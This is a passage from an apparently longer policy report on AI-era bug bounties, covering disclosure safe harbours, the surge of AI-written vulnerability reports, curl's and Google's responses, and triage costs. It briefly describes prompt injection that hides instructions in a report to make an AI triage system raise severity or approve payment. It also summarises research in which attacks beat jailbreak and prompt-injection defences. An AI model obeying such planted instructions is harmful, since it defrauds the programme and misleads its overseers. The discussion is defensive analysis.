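Companies' promises to people who report flaws have improved since 2024, but mainly for conventional security research. In its disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith. It also lets them publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same flaw to other companies. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate email address, but a tester may not know whether the promise covers the testing that led to the report. Anthropic alone decides who has acted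 in good faith, and its promise doesn't mention account bans.

HackerOne now records whether a company's programme has a safe harbour for AI research, separately from a general one. For Anthropic's disclosure channel, the general safe harbour was marked as present and the AI field was blank. The blank field may mean little, because Anthropic has since closed that channel and moved its reports to a bounty programme.

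The clearest change came in 2026, when Anthropic opened a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and excludes jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons, for which Anthropic still requires secrecy. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Testers without an agreement might therefore have no clear protection, even if they reported everything they found.

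No company can protect testers from every law. A developer can't give anyone permission to possess child sexual abuse material, for example, so people who test image generators need legal advice before they start.

Testers may also have to give up their anonymity to be protected from bans. Anthropic's bounty rules require participants to create accounts with a HackerOne email address and to label their traffic with their HackerOne username. This helps the company confirm reports and could also help staff tell a tester from an attacker before closing an account. But a tester who fears being sued, or who works for a competitor, may prefer to stay anonymous and risk a ban.

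## What happens when AI does the searching and writes the reports?

A reporting channel works only if somebody has time to read the reports. In 2026 many maintainers of ordinary software no longer had enough time, because anyone could have an AI model search a program for flaws and write up the results at almost no cost. Google was the largest company to close a channel for this reason. On October 1 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go.

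### Google's pause and earlier closures

The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google is still handling reports it received before October and may accept reports of some flaws that affect its cloud products through a separate bounty. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that Google also still accepts supply-chain reports, which concern ways to tamper with software before it reaches users. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but did not commit to accepting product reports again then.

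Google blamed a sharp increase in automated reports and said the "vast majority" of them were invalid, as Markovic also reports. The announcement gave no percentage, and most reports were invalid even before the increase. In 2024 Brown and Jaycox wrote that only about one in six reports across Google's bounties led to a fix. The number of invalid reports may therefore have changed more than their share of all reports.

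Several other programmes had already cut back. The curl project, whose data-transfer software has billions of installations, ended its bounty on January 31, 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in less than seven years. The Internet Bug Bounty, which a group of software companies had funded since 2012, had paused submissions by early April (CSO Online, *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*, 2026). That left Node.js, a widely used platform for web applications, without money for rewards, though it still accepts reports (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*).

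Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* also reports that the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April, and that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, most of them false alarms or poor AI-written reports. In July, GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private programs (Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

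The increase in reports reached some projects before others. In the year before curl closed its bounty, reports to curl rose sharply, while those to comparable projects, including Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly, according to HackerOne's figures. Stenberg suspected that money largely explained this but could not say why curl suffered more than other projects that also paid. By April 2026, maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had told him they were seeing the same thing.

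### The cost of reading reports

Checking reported flaws now costs far more than finding them. Slides by Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast sells security software and may have picked a striking case, but half an hour per finding is a modest estimate. Each report to curl occupied three or four people, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. Some of these people had only three hours a week for curl.

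How long reviewers spend to find one real vulnerability also depends on the share of reports that are valid. Suppose every report takes two hours to review. If 15% are valid, reviewers spend about 13 hours for each valid report. If the share falls to 3%, they spend about 67 hours.

That calculation assumes that bad reports take as long as good ones, which used to be wrong. Stenberg wrote in an earlier post that the worst reports took only a few minutes to dismiss, while a long, convincing and mistaken one could take a great deal of work. If a valid report takes *v* hours, an invalid one takes *w* hours and a share *p* of reports are valid, the time per valid report is:

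*v* + *w* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

With *v* at two hours and *w* at 15 minutes, a bounty where 3% of reports are valid takes about 10 hours of work per valid report, rather than 67. But if the share stays at 15% and *w* rises from 15 minutes to two hours, the work per valid report rises from 3.4 hours to 13.3. These figures are illustrative too, but they show that better-written reports can make a bounty take about four times as much work to run, even if the same proportion are valid.

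### Are the reports getting better?

curl's maintainers have published more about the quality of their reports than most. Their figures fell sharply and then recovered:

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 (477 reports) | 15% | 19% |
| 2025 | Under 5% | Not reported |
| 2026, before November | 15–16% in the spring | About 43% |
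| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 (45 reports) | 11% | 80% |

In 2025 many reports described functions that did not exist or crashes that never happened. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that such reports had stopped being a problem by April, although curl was receiving about twice as many reports overall as in 2025. By October, he believed AI had helped with every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he refused to call these recent reports slop because they were usually accurate, though far too long.

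It is hard to say why the reports improved, because curl stopped paying for them at the end of January and more advanced AI models came out in February. Ending the payments may have driven away people who made up flaws for money, or the new models may have produced fewer false reports. The number of reports kept rising after the payments stopped, so money can't have been the main reason there were so many.

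The November batch came from a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. It sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, many with suggested patches. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the last one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% confirmation rate is not quite comparable with earlier rates, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

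This result may also explain how Google could complain of invalid reports while Stenberg praised their accuracy. Of the 45 findings, 41 described something worth fixing, but a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities would have rejected 40. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had complained in March of both invented explanations and real coding mistakes in places where they could do little harm. AI tools have improved faster at finding bugs than at judging whether a bug matters. Stenberg points out that human reporters are often bad at judging this too.

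Accurate reports have not made the maintainers' work easier. In May they received more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post quoted by Willison (2026). They accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3 (Pinggy, *curl's Summer of Bliss*, 2026). In October about ten arrived each day over a weekend and the following days, Stenberg (2026) wrote in a weekly newsletter. Assuming two hours per report for illustration, that is 20 hours of work a day for a small team.

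On October 26, curl began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The added risk is probably small for minor flaws, because people with the same AI tools can find many of them anyway. But the change is a retreat from coordinated disclosure, and the maintainers made it because they were exhausted.

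### What AI finds when someone checks the results

Ignoring AI-written reports would leave real vulnerabilities open. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person had found. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company's skilled staff as well as its tools, and says the staff also wrote dozens of changes to the code. Google's AI agent PageBreak found over 500 flaws of one common type in Google's web applications.

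XBOW, an automated testing tool, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking with 285 reported vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who leads the work on XBOW, attributed its success to checking findings with conventional programs instead of language models. A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for such checks. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

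The people who receive reports are using AI as well. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company sorts its bounty reports. It received more than 1,390 in the first half of 2026, and at 30 to 60 minutes each, checking them by hand would take engineers 27 to 53 hours a week. Instead, an AI model assesses whether a realistic attacker would gain anything from the flaw, and a separate review then makes its own assessment before it has access to the first. If the report looks promising, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. This costs about $2 per report, and a person makes the final decision.

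Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports and found that it agreed with the company's engineers 85% of the time. But if only 15% of reports were valid, a system that rejected everything would also agree 85% of the time, and it would miss every real flaw. Elastic's system does better than that, since engineers had accepted 68% of the reports it recommended accepting in a 300-report sample. They had rejected the other 32%, so they have good reason to keep the final decision.

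A finder could also use a report to attack the AI that reads it, by hiding an instruction to raise the report's severity rating or approve a payment. Elastic considers this the most likely attack because it needs no special access, so it doesn't let the AI send messages or pay anyone. AI developers would have another problem if they copied this system for reports of harmful answers. Elastic can run a reported attack to see whether it works, but the automatic judges of harmful answers described earlier were right only slightly more than half the time on difficult cases.

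### Do people find what automated testers miss?

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, compares people and programs more directly as testers of AI models. The researchers examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Automated attacks adapted to each defence beat most of the 12 over 90% of the time. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people beat every defence they faced. The crowd was therefore at least as good as the best programs, but this doesn't show that a typical person was, because hundreds of people shared the work and a defence fails if any of them finds a way through.

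In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Kara Sprague (2026), the chief executive of HackerOne, argues that people will keep an advantage because everyone who relies on the same few AI models will miss the same flaws. Sprague reasons that running one model a hundred times produces variations of one kind, while thousands of independent researchers start from different places. HackerOne makes its money from human testing, so Sprague has a financial interest in this conclusion.

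Some independent evidence supports this. The curl project receives detailed duplicate reports from people who have evidently run the same tools. One of the automated attack tools described earlier also mostly reworded a few tricks. If several testers' tools keep finding the same flaws, the testers will probably miss many other flaws in common.

A case from August 2026 supports half of the claim. Stenberg wrote on August 24 that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how Aisle then ran its own AI system, which produced 29 reports, and six of its findings became published vulnerabilities. Tools from two leading developers had missed all six flaws. Aisle was advertising its product, and one success doesn't show that its system is generally better,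 but a second automated tool can sometimes supply the variety that Sprague expects from people. Sprague's article allows for this and recommends checking an AI model's work with "a different model, a different method or a different mind."

HackerOne also reports that researchers earned more than $47 million through its platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. Sprague takes this as a sign that AI isn't replacing them. But *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 85% of the researchers in a HackerOne survey said they were building their AI skills. Higher payments to people who use AI don't show how much of the work the people did themselves.

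Sprague's most plausible example is the business-logic flaw, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Nothing crashes, so a tester has to know what the business intended. Many flaws in AI models are like this. The Singaporean tester who noticed that a model had matched three prisoners' crimes to ethnic stereotypes also relied on knowing what the answer should look like. A developer could measure how much people add by including automated tools in the kind of separate-team trial described earlier and comparing the distinct flaws that people and tools each found.

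### Remedies and their cost to newcomers

Many programmes have tried to discourage bad reports, usually by making it harder or less rewarding to submit one. That can also keep out the newcomers community testing is supposed to attract.

**Deposits.** A finder would pay a small deposit with each report and get it back if the report was sound. curl used to pay about $500 for a low-severity flaw, so someone submitting AI-written reports with a 3% chance of success could expect an average of $15 for each. A $16 deposit, lost whenever a report failed, would wipe out that profit but hardly matter to a finder who was right half the time. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and a fee would put off some people with real findings. A deposit would be especially hard on newcomers who have little money or can't easily pay online. Someone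 reporting an AI flaw that appears once in fifty attempts could also lose the deposit because the reviewer tried it only once.

**Reputation.** HackerOne now gives priority to people with a record of valid, original reports. According to Lee in *Navigating the AI Wave*, it can also distinguish an experienced researcher from a new account that relies entirely on automated tools. Rewarding good reporters works better than punishing bad ones, who can open another account, as curl found when it tried bans. But newcomers now wait longer for an answer, even if their reports are excellent, as Sprague acknowledges. This could be a serious problem for AI testing, since talented attackers can come from unexpected backgrounds, like the lawyer who did so well on Gray Swan's platform. HackerOne could reduce the harm by promptly reviewing a random sample of newcomers' reports.

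**Proof.** In March, Google began to require stronger evidence for some types of report, such as a reproduction in its testing system or a repair that the project had already accepted (CSO Online (2026)). Seven months later it paused product reports, so the rule evidently didn't reduce the number of reports enough. A working demonstration rules out invented flaws, but Stenberg says AI can now produce a demonstration with "a prompt or two", and many of the bugs that AI demonstrates are harmless. Newcomers can usually show that a flaw is real, especially with AI's help, but getting a repair accepted is much harder because it takes programming skill and the maintainers' cooperation. For flaws in AI models, developers could instead ask how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, and pay for the computing time that repeated attempts require.

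**Payment for repairs.** The Internet Bug Bounty had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. When HackerOne paused the scheme, it said that flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed. Google suggests that researchers try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for fixes. Repairs are easier to screen than reports. For example, curl can run about 200 automatic checks on a proposed change before anyone reads it. However, Stenberg says that a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix and that deciding whether it is a vulnerability takes longer. Paying for repairs would leave most of that work to the maintainers. AI-written changes have also become so common that curl limits each contributor to two open changes at a time. Paying for repairs also favours experienced programmers over people who merely notice a problem, and outsiders can't repair a closed AI model.

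**Human supervision.** HackerOne holds researchers responsible for the quality of everything they submit, even if a tool wrote it, and Gray Swan requires a person to be in charge of each agent. Such rules require only time from newcomers, which makes them the fairest of these remedies, but they are hard to enforce. When curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, they were honest for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it, according to the Linux news site LWN. A more practical rule would require something a careless person would find hard to provide. Stenberg would like finders to open with a short paragraph explaining the problem in their own words, and a reviewer could follow it up with a question or two. People who don't write English well could do this in their own language, since reviewers can have it translated.

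Programmes can also pay less for what AI finds easily. SecurityWeek reports that Google has cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser to a tenth of their former value, while still offering up to $250,000 for a complete attack. Google still expects its total payments for 2026 to rise. Lower rewards for easy flaws make sense for a company, because it needn't pay people to repeat a search it can run itself. But newcomers used to learn the trade and earn their first money on those flaws. If programmes stop paying for them, beginners will need another way to start, such as the training exercises that Gray Swan keeps open between its contests.
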